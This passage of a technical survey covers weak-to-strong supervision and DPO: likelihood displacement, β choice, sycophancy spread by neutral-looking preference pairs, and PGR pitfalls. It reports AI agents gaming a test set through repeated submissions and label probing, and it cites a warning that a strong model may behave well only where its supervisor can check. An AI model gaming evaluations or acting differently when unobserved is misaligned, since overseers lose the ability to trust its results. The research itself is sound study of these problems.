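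The CHES score is worth computing for pairs from a trajectory tree. The shared beginning cancels in the DPO loss but still affects CHES. If P, A and B are the summed embeddings of the shared beginning, the chosen continuation and the rejected continuation, the score is (P + A)·(B − A). Embeddings from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected continuation tends to raise the score. An agent that fails by repeating itself until it runs out of steps would produce such pairs. Razin and colleagues did not study agents, so this is only a possible problem to check for.

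Their most worrying result came from training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contrasted two similar answers, like "No" and "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores instead raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Two responses sampled from the same weak model can easily be this similar.

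A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for giving the chosen response a higher probability. This also prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering worked better. With weak pairs, however, the term trains the strong model to imitate responses that may be worse than its own, and Geng and colleagues found that such imitation lowers the score. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an SFT term largely kept the chosen responses from losing probability, but performance on tasks outside the training target still got worse. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO with an SFT term scored about half as well as ordinary DPO.

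With weak pairs, a fall in the chosen response's probability can be desirable. If the strong model can write something better than either response, training should shift probability from both of them to the better response. The fall alone doesn't prove that training failed, but it is a reason to read what the model now writes.

### What to look for in the training log

The loss and the margin between the two implicit rewards don't show whether displacement has occurred, so the log should include each reward separately. Dividing a reward by β gives the change in log-probability. If β = 0.1 and the chosen response's reward is −0.5, its log-probability has fallen by 5, so the response has less than 1% of its original probability.

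*ACPO* (2026) shows a typical pattern in models that take images as well as text. The chosen reward rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25, leaving a margin of 27 that looked like success. *ACPO* treats the fall in the chosen reward as displacement, but a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more probable than before training. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the end of training with the start, so this case would not count. A chosen reward that has peaked is an early warning of displacement, which occurs only once the reward drops below zero.

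Once a chosen response starts losing probability during training, it rarely recovers by itself. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later epoch. After one epoch, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time. This fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. The probabilities and GPT-4's preference for the trained model fell together, but this does not prove that one decline caused the other.

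Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty behind DPO. In the usual derivation, the KL penalty covers every possible response. They prove that the same loss follows if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For a response whose probability has changed by a factor t, that penalty is proportional to t ln t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the best solution under the narrower penalty cuts every response in the dataset to 37% of its original probability or less.

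The proposed SquaredPO loss has its lowest penalty at t = 1. In effect, it replaces β with β/t, so the restraint doubles when a response's probability halves. The SquaredPO model still won 51.0% of comparisons after four epochs. But the test covered only one model and one dataset, and after a single epoch ordinary DPO did about as well, so stopping early may be enough.

Reward curves don't show where the lost probability went. Some of it can go to whatever the model was already most confident about, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes as the squeezing effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement is especially risky in mathematics and reasoning, because only a few responses are correct. The practical test is to generate responses from each saved checkpoint and score them.

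### Choosing β and the reference model

A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, which protects it from collapse but can also prevent it from learning. In ScienceWorld, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score of Ye and colleagues' strong model from 54.9 to 49.2, below the SFT baseline. Whether weak supervision appeared to help or harm therefore depended on β. They report 55.4 for the same method in their main results, so two runs can differ by half a point, but that is much less than the 5.7-point drop. They report no results for β below 0.1.

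Lower values may well have been better. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4. The table gives the models' length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often the Mistral model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on new pairs.

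| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B | Chosen response more probable (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 70.4% |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1, but close to the point of failure. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 erased the Tülu model's whole gain. The last column would have been a poor guide for choosing β, since Mistral ranked pairs best at the setting where its score had already dropped. Liu and colleagues found that a small β produced extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, which probably made the model unstable. A sweep should therefore use small steps and select β by score on the task.

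Values of β are not always comparable between programs, because some programs average the log ratio over the tokens of a response instead of summing it. Recent training runs on the Olmo 3 data use β = 5, which would be enormous in the table above. But for a 500-token response, a β of 5 on the average is equivalent to a β of 0.01 on the sum.

Ye and colleagues use the weak model as the reference in their objective, which changes how much each pair influences training. Suppose the strong model starts with log-probabilities of −20 for the chosen trajectory and −28 for the rejected one, while the weak model's are −30 and −25. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards start at +1.0 and −0.3. The DPO loss then starts at 0.24 and the pair's weight in the update at 0.21, instead of the 0.69 and 0.5 they would be if the reference were a copy of the starting strong model. Training would therefore concentrate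 on pairs where the strong model does not yet favor the chosen trajectory over the rejected one more than the weak model does.

Liu and colleagues tested the opposite case, using reference models stronger than the model being trained. A stronger reference helped only when it was similar to the trained model, probably in its design or pretraining data. They did not test weaker references, so a weaker reference is worth comparing with the standard one.

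### A model that lost the signal in its router

Another part of the training program sometimes causes damage even when the pairs and the DPO settings are sound. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses only 2.8 billion for any one token. In 26 of its layers, a component called the router sends each token to 6 of 64 small networks, called experts.

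Its developers trained it with DPO on about 150,000 of the Olmo 3 project's delta learning pairs. Training converged, but the model then scored below the SFT checkpoint on benchmarks. The same recipe did not cause this drop in an ordinary model without experts.

The developers suspected load balancing, which keeps all experts in use during training. One part adds a bias to each expert's routing score and adjusts it after every step, by 0.001 in pretraining. DPO used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸. If the bias kept its pretraining rate, it could drift by up to 0.44 over DPO's roughly 440 steps, while a typical weight would move by a few hundred-thousandths at most. Changes in routing could then easily outweigh anything the model learned from the pairs.

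Measurements supported the suspicion. The top expert differed from the SFT model's choice for 54% of tokens with load balancing on, compared with 5% with it off. The developers then kept it off, and DPO raised the average on twelve benchmarks from 71.58 to 72.67. They switched off two balancing mechanisms at once and reported no score for the failed run, so it is unclear how large the damage was and how much each mechanism contributed to it.

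The repaired run lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, from 81.51 to 77.08. In the same comparison, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B fell from 81.89 to 77.26 at its DPO stage. Two quite different models lost almost the same amount after training on the same kind of pairs, which suggests that the pairs caused the loss, not the router.

### Copying a weak model's change instead of its answers

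One way to avoid training the strong model on preference pairs is to train the weak model on them first. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, then teach the strong model the change that this training made in the weak one. Let q_w(y) and p_w(y) be the probabilities the weak model gives to a response before and after its preference training. Let q_s(y) and p_s(y) be the strong model's original and current probabilities. The loss is the average over responses of

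(1/length) · [γ ln(p_s(y)/q_s(y)) − ln(p_w(y)/q_w(y))]²

The positive number γ sets the scale of the change. If the weak model's training multiplied a response's probability by 1.5, the strong model should multiply it by 1.5 when γ = 1 and by 1.5², or 2.25, when γ = 0.5. The method needs only single responses, and rejected ones work too. Because each response has its own target, the strong model cannot satisfy the loss by lowering the probability of every response. But if DPO lowered the probabilities of chosen responses in the weak model, the strong model will learn to lower them too.

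The assumption is that the change training made to the weak model, in effect its implicit reward, is a sound measure of quality. The weak model need not write good responses, but training must have changed it in a way that would also improve the strong model.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares chat responses, DPO raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct from 2.4 to 4.0. Transferring that change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct raised the larger model from 39.7 to 49.6, while applying DPO directly to the larger model left it at 39.3. With the transfer, the larger model's average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 65.5 to 66.6, so the transfer mostly changed the way the model answered rather than its knowledge.

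Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why the strong model gains so much more than the weak one. γ may be part of the reason, because any value below 1 amplifies the change by design, and they used 0.1 in a dialogue experiment. The DPO baseline may also have been too weak, since the β values they tried in that experiment, from 0.1 to 5, were all above the best values in the sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan.

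DPO had not improved the 0.5B model, yet transferring its change still brought the 7B model's score to 45.0. The weak model's score is therefore a poor guide to what its change will do. Zhu and colleagues also applied the difference between the 1.5B model's pretrained and instruction-tuned versions to a pretrained 7B model, but this raised the 7B model's score only from 7.7 to 9.3. They attribute the small gain to SFT's reliance on the knowledge in good data. All these models belong to one family, and nobody has shown that the change transfers between families. The method also copies every change that training made in the weak model, including unwanted ones.

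### Neutral-looking pairs that taught a model to give in

The clearest evidence that preference pairs can spread an unwanted trait concerns sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues, traces this behavior through the training of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

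The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 of its models answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer. It was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning, so later training did not reverse the increase.

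About half of the DPO data consisted of delta learning pairs, with a response from Qwen3-32B as the preferred one and a response from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. In most of the rest, the responses came from a pool of 23 models, and GPT-4.1 had picked the better one. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on different parts of the data.

| Further training of OLMo-3-7B after SFT | Correct answers abandoned |
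|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the data | 31.6% |
| DPO on delta learning pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

The main text gives 35% for the delta learning pairs, while the appendix gives the 38.1% shown here. Both figures are higher than the rate for the full data and far above Qwen3-32B's 13.6%, so the student became much more sycophantic than the model that wrote its chosen responses.

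Reversing the labels almost eliminated sycophancy, but it isn't a usable remedy because accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Much of this drop occurred because the trained model had learned from the small model to write long answers, which the test cut off before they named an option. Among answers that did name an option, accuracy still fell from about 57% to 50%.

The effect also appeared with six methods other than DPO that learn from a contrast between good and bad responses, with rates from 32.4% to 44.5%. The 44.5% figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's replies to the objections contained no readable answer. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the model picks up much of the trait from the contrast itself.

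A test on Tülu 3 separates the effect of the response sources from the effect of the prompts. DPO on the original data, which GPT-4o had judged, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used new responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

DPO on the pairs made OLMo-3-7B yield to vague objections, but the training had little effect when the user named a particular wrong option. In those cases, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% of the time afterwards.

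### Why filtering did not remove the trait

The training data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. A language model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one in just 10.6% of cases. Someone reading these pairs would have concluded that they discourage sycophancy.

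Blank and colleagues then used the model's internal activations to look for the responsible examples. Discarding 60,000 examples with this technique made no difference, although discarding 30,000 had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. They also used a second method to select the 25,000 pairs expected to encourage sycophancy most, but training on these raised the sycophancy rate by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs.

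Their experiments with dataset size help explain this. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 random delta learning pairs, 27.3% after 50,000, and 33.0% after 100,000. If each pair adds a little, no small group of pairs is responsible for the trait, and those left after filtering are enough to teach it.

The mathematics of preference learning shows how this can happen. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given two responses a and b without labels, the odds that a is the chosen one are

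[C(a) · R(b)] / [C(b) · R(a)]

where C(a) is the probability that C writes a. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward of ln(C(y)/R(y)). Quality does not appear in this expression. The reward is simply higher for whatever C writes more often than R.

If C answers a question correctly 80% of the time and R 40%, a correct answer gets 1.8 more reward than a wrong one. If C uses a stock phrase in 10% of its responses and R in 1%, a response with the phrase gets 2.4 more reward than one without it. Training can therefore reinforce a harmless habit more strongly than correctness, because the reward depends on the ratio of the two models' odds. Any trait that separates the sources, wanted or not, can pass to the student this way.

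This reasoning covers only the kinds of responses in the data. It does not explain why a difference between two models should carry over to arguments with users, which the data almost entirely lack. Experiments show that it does carry over, presumably because of how the student represents related behaviours.

Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 more student models on responses from other pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. The log ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' rates. This is strong evidence that the choice of sources matters, but the exact cause is less certain.

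The appendix covers 16 pairings, including the original one. The position of the more sycophantic source correctly predicts whether the student ends above or below the SFT rate in 14 of them. The position of the larger source also predicts this correctly in 14, but the two rules disagree on four pairings. The sycophancy rule is correct for the two OLMo pairings, and the size rule is correct for the two that combine Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-4B. Because larger models tend to be more sycophantic, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of other differences that come with size.

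### Checks on the sources and the trained model

The pairs may show no sign of unwanted behaviour, so the first check is to test the two sources that produced them. Both should go through the same tests for traits such as giving in to objections, needless refusals, false confidence and ignoring explicit instructions. Rare traits need many trials because the ratio of the chosen source's rate to the rejected source's rate depends heavily on the smaller rate. If the rejected source shows a trait in 0 of 100 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the chosen source's rate is 12%, the ratio could then be 4 or 400.

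Blank and colleagues sensibly recommend using sources with similar rates of sycophancy, but this is not sufficient. Qwen3-14B's rate was 5.3% and Qwen3-4B's was 6.7%, yet training a student to prefer the larger model's responses doubled the student's rate to 24.5%.

Drawing responses from several models offers more protection if each model supplies both chosen and rejected responses and a judge decides between them. The same is true for the stylistic shortcuts that Curci and colleagues found. The protection depends on the judge and the pool, since training on the GPT-judged half of the Olmo 3 data still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Larger models tend to write the responses that judges prefer, so their habits remain more common among the chosen responses. Limiting how often each model's responses may win can reduce this imbalance.

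The trained model needs the same behavioural tests as its sources, and testing only a small pilot is not enough. Sycophancy rose by less than two points with 10,000 delta learning pairs, which a test of a few hundred conversations would miss, but by 20 points with 100,000 pairs. The tests should run on checkpoints throughout the full training run, with the SFT model as the baseline. If a trait grows with the original labels but falls in a copy trained with the labels reversed, it probably comes from the contrast between the two sources. Replacing one of the sources is then more likely to help than searching for bad examples.

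## Judging whether weak supervision worked

A strong model that outscores its weak supervisor after training may have learned nothing from the supervisor. It may already have been better before training, or it might have improved as much by training on its own attempts. Ruling out these explanations takes a few extra runs, and a result without those runs supports only a narrow conclusion.

### What to compare the result with

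The easiest comparison is with the original strong model, given a good prompt. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 14.8% of AlfWorld tasks with a plain prompt and 31.2% when prompted to reason before each action. A weakly supervised model that completed 30% would have doubled the plain-prompt score but still done worse than the model prompted to reason. Wen and colleagues include a heavily optimised prompt among their baselines, which guards against crediting weak supervision with a gain that prompting alone could achieve.

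Weak models usually learn their task from some correct labels or expert trajectories, and the strong model could train on those directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the two approaches with an outperforming ratio, which is the strong model's error after training on the available correct labels divided by its error after training on the weak model's labels. Both errors are measured above the unavoidable minimum. If they are 0.12 and 0.15, the ratio is 0.8, and direct training would have been more accurate and used fewer resources.

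With preference pairs, the pilot's runs on reversed labels and on pairs without a quality gap are worth repeating at full scale. SFT on the chosen responses is also worth adding, to test whether imitation would have been enough. Each of these runs needs its own learning rate search, because a control that fails due to a bad learning rate makes the main run look better than it is.

One can test whether the weak model was necessary by training the strong model on its own attempts, with the same computing budget and scorer. The result can again depend on the training method. *Trial and Error* (2024), which introduced ETO, gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat in WebShop without any expert data. The untrained model scored 17.9. Imitating its own successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, while DPO alone on pairs of its own attempts lowered it to 12.5. Doing both in turn gave 51.2. Someone who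 tried only DPO would have concluded that the model could not learn from its own exploration.

When several weak models supply the labels, the strong model can also be compared with the best of them. Li and Cai show that three results do not imply one another: beating the combined weak labels, beating the best single weak model, and matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the combined labels have an error of 0.20, the strong model trained on them has an error of 0.15, and one of the weak models has an error of 0.10. The strong model has improved on its labels, but it would be better to use that weak model and skip the training.

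All of these comparisons lose their value if the test set was used to choose the method. Wen and colleagues let their AI agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The agents picked the random seed that happened to score best, trained the next model from it and repeated the process. They also changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR went up. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The final test should therefore contain only examples that were not used to choose the method, its settings or the checkpoint.

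### When the PGR misleads

The PGR can be positive even when training lowers the strong model's score. Yuan and colleagues use a version whose ceiling is the score of the strong model trained with reinforcement learning. Their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.2% to 52.0% on MATH after training with a teacher that scored 32.2%. The ceiling was 80.2%, so the PGR was (52.0 − 32.2) / (80.2 − 32.2), or 41%.

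Le and colleagues got a PGR of −1,315% in one case and 1,537.5% in another, both because the gap between the weak model and the ceiling was tiny. In the second case, the weak model had an accuracy of 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the weakly supervised model 89.20%. The gap of 0.08 points amounts to one pair in a test set of 1,222. The ceiling's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If it had been 0.42 points lower, the PGR would have been about −360%, with no change in the weakly supervised model.

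*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling. If the weak model scores 60 and the ceiling is 58, a strong model that scores 57 does worse than both but has a PGR of 150%.

A poorly trained ceiling is harder to notice when its scores look reasonable. Ye and colleagues' Llama-2-13B ceiling scored 58.3 on WebShop. They followed the evaluation set-up of *Trial and Error*, where the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 63.1 after ordinary SFT and Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 70.7 with ETO. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the two papers used slightly different training sets and *Trial and Error* used the chat versions of the models. But if the ceiling were 70.7, the PGR of tree search would fall from 88% to 42%.

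Comparing PGRs across different weak models is also risky, because a better weak model raises the baseline. If the ceiling is 80, a weak model scoring 40 and a strong model scoring 60 give a PGR of 50%. A weak model scoring 60 and a strong model scoring 68 give a PGR of only 40%, although the second strong model is better. Yang and colleagues calculated PGRs for several weak models and found the differences uninformative.

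It is safer to report four scores, each with a margin of error: the weak model's, the strong model's before and after weak supervision, and the ceiling. The PGR divides by the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling, so it is a useful summary only when that gap is several times the margin of error.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Most experiments test the strong model on the same kind of data it trained on. In May 2026, Le and colleagues examined what happens when the data change. They used three datasets of preferences for helpful responses (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three for harmless ones (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained the weak model on correct labels for half of one dataset and had it label the other half for the strong model. They tested the strong model on new pairs from the same dataset and from the other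 two in its group. They ran the experiment with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion.

The table shows the accuracy of the Llama models after training on HelpSteer3. ANCHOR is the remedy that Le and colleagues propose.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Strong model, weak labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
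| Strong model, weak labels and ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Strong model, correct labels from the test dataset | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The weakly supervised model scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but barely better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The weak labels explain only part of this failure, because a model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% for one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself.

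The averages over all datasets and both model families show the same pattern. On changed data, the weakly supervised models trailed models trained on correct labels from the test dataset by 6.37 points. Models trained on correct labels from the original dataset still trailed by 5.22 points, so the weak labels accounted for the other 1.15. On matched data, weak labels lowered performance by 1.01 points, so they did only slightly more damage when the data changed. The strong models' average lead over their weak supervisors was larger on changed data, at 2.4 points compared with 1.2 on matched data.

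Le and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model trained on a single dataset transfers poorly, whoever labels it. The paper presents them as a hidden weakness of weak supervision, but they support that conclusion less well. Data closer to the intended use would solve much more of the problem than better labels for the same dataset.

The ANCHOR paper suggests that fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the strong model towards features specific to the training dataset. As evidence, it compares the activations of the trained models with those of the original model, using two standard similarity measures, and finds the largest changes in the middle and final layers. It also fits a linear classifier to the frozen trained models' activations, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, this classifier reached 55.1% after ordinary weak training and 60.0% after training with ANCHOR, so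 ordinary training had left less information about preferences that a linear classifier could use.

This evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. The similarity measures show that the activations moved away from the original model's, but not that they moved towards features of HelpSteer3. The datasets also differ in many ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and 34% of RAIL pairs. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes or show that changed activations are the only cause.

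ANCHOR, short for representation anchoring, penalises the change in activations directly:

loss = preference loss + λ · average squared change in the final layer's activations

The change is relative to a frozen copy of the original strong model, and the average covers only the response tokens. With λ = 0.0001, the method took about 14% longer to train than ordinary weak supervision. On changed data, it reduced the average loss from weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points. The weakly supervised models trained with this method scored 0.11 points above those trained on correct labels when the data matched.

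The gains in the table are much larger than the average improvement on changed data, which was 0.9 points. In one case, a strong Qwen model trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its weak supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. The comparison with correct labels also slightly favours ANCHOR, because the models trained on correct labels did not use its penalty. The penalty might have improved them too, in which case the remaining gap between weak and correct labels would be larger than 0.23 points.

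Simpler methods had some of the same effect. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the lead over the weak model on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 3.8 points, while ANCHOR raised it to 8.2. Penalizing changes to the parameters instead of the activations worked better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic Helpful. Early stopping is therefore worth trying first, and ANCHOR is worth trying if the model must work on data unlike its training set.

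### A worked case: the Qwen2.5 agents

Ye and colleagues repeated their agent experiment with Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model and Qwen2.5-14B as the strong one. The last column shows the AlfWorld percentages converted to numbers of tasks.

| Model | WebShop | AlfWorld | AlfWorld tasks solved (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after SFT | 65.5 | 58.2 | 78 |
| 14B after SFT | 71.7 | 61.9 | 83 |
| 14B after Tree DPO | 72.3 | 62.7 | 84 |
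| 14B after tree search (MCTS) | 76.1 | 65.7 | 88 |

The first condition is that the strong model can represent better behaviour than the weak one shows. After SFT on expert trajectories, the 14B model led the 7B model by 6.2 points in WebShop and five tasks in AlfWorld. This supports the condition, though the five-task lead could be luck. Stronger evidence comes from *GAGPO* (2026), where reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 95.6% in AlfWorld and 90.3 in WebShop. The test conditions may differ, but a 14B model of the same family can very probably represent much better behaviour than any row in the table shows.

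Coverage, the second condition, also looks good. The 7B model solved 78 of 134 unfamiliar AlfWorld tasks, so its attempts at the training tasks probably included many successes, but Ye and colleagues do not report how those successes were spread over tasks. The WebShop score is weaker evidence, because 65.5 is an average reward and could come from many partly correct purchases or fewer perfect ones. The environments scored the attempts, so neither number shows how well the 7B model judges attempts.

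Only the Tree DPO row tests the third condition, that the preference pairs reflect real differences in quality. Tree DPO solved one more AlfWorld task than SFT. Its average WebShop score was 0.6 points higher, which over 200 test tasks equals the reward for 1.2 perfect purchases. Differences this small are no evidence that the pairs were informative, but they don't show that the pairs were useless either, because tests of this size would not detect a modest real effect.

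Tree search produced the larger gains, 4.4 points in WebShop and five tasks in AlfWorld. It uses no preference pairs, so its success is evidence for the value of coverage and the environment's scoring, not of the pairs.

The AlfWorld gain alone is weak evidence. Even if the two models disagreed on only those five tasks, one of two equally good models would win all five 6% of the time. In WebShop, if the per-task difference in reward had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error would be about 4.2 points, just under the measured gain. The similar gains with Llama models make it more likely that the improvement is real.

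It is unclear whether the weak model caused the improvement. Ye and colleagues report no Qwen model trained on its own attempts, although they did run ETO with Llama. In *Trial and Error*, ETO improved Llama-2-7B-Chat by 4.3 points in WebShop and 5.2 points on unseen AlfWorld tasks after SFT, without any weaker model. Those gains are about as large as those from tree search here, but the comparison is rough because ETO also used expert trajectories as the preferred examples.

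The SFT baseline might also have improved with more of the same training. *Agent-G²* (2026) reports a WebShop score of 86.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B after SFT, compared with 71.7 for the 14B baseline. Part of that difference may come from the test conditions, since the smaller model's AlfWorld score of 56.3% is more in line with the table. Training the 14B model for longer on the expert trajectories would show whether the weak attempts added anything that extra training would not.

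The Qwen experiment also lacks an untouched 14B model, SFT on the chosen trajectories, reversed or random pairs, repeated runs and a ceiling. PGR can't be calculated without a ceiling. If we use the *GAGPO* scores as the ceiling, tree search has a PGR of about 43% in WebShop and 20% in AlfWorld, but the SFT baseline already has 25% and 10%.

In the Qwen experiments, the 14B model ended up better than its weak supervisor, and imitating the weak model's best attempts probably improved it beyond SFT on expert data, at least in WebShop. The results do not show that Tree DPO helps or that the attempts had to come from a weaker model. Nor do they justify Ye and colleagues' broader conclusion that their method works whatever the model's architecture. Someone with the same models should start with tree search and run it on the 14B model's own attempts as well.

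### How these experiments differ from human supervision

Some of this research is meant to show whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Even a result that passes every comparison above is weaker evidence about that question than about the models tested.

Pretraining text contains competent human work, which is one of the two differences already described. Burns and colleagues think their models had very likely read simple science questions much like those in one of their test sets. A model that surpasses people may have learned its best abilities through reinforcement learning, with no human examples to imitate, and those abilities may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that familiarity with a task helps prompting more than fine-tuning, so good results from a few examples in a prompt may be an especially poor guide to results with future models.

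Today's agents offer a way to test this. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate in AlfWorld from 14.8% to about 90%. Researchers could use reinforcement learning to give a strong model an ability, keep examples of that ability out of the other training data, and see whether a weak supervisor can elicit it on new tasks.

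Human errors may also be easier to imitate than a small model's. Pretraining text is full of human errors, so a capable model may be able to predict what a reviewer would wrongly approve before it sees any labels. Larger models tend to copy fewer of a small model's errors, but this may therefore not hold when the supervisors are human.

Researchers also have correct labels while they develop their methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against these labels many times, although they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. People supervising a more capable model could not use correct labels to tune the length of training or choose between methods on the tasks that matter most.

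A strong model may also behave well only where the weak one can check it, as Wenkai Yang and colleagues warned in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024).

Human supervisors have some advantages over the weak models in these experiments. People can have one model criticise another's answer, or break a problem into parts they can judge, while the weak models mostly label examples or attempt tasks without such help. Burns and colleagues propose testing the analogy between weak models and human supervisors by having people with little knowledge, such as eight-year-old schoolchildren, supervise today's strongest models. These supervisors would make human errors, and adults could still score the result.
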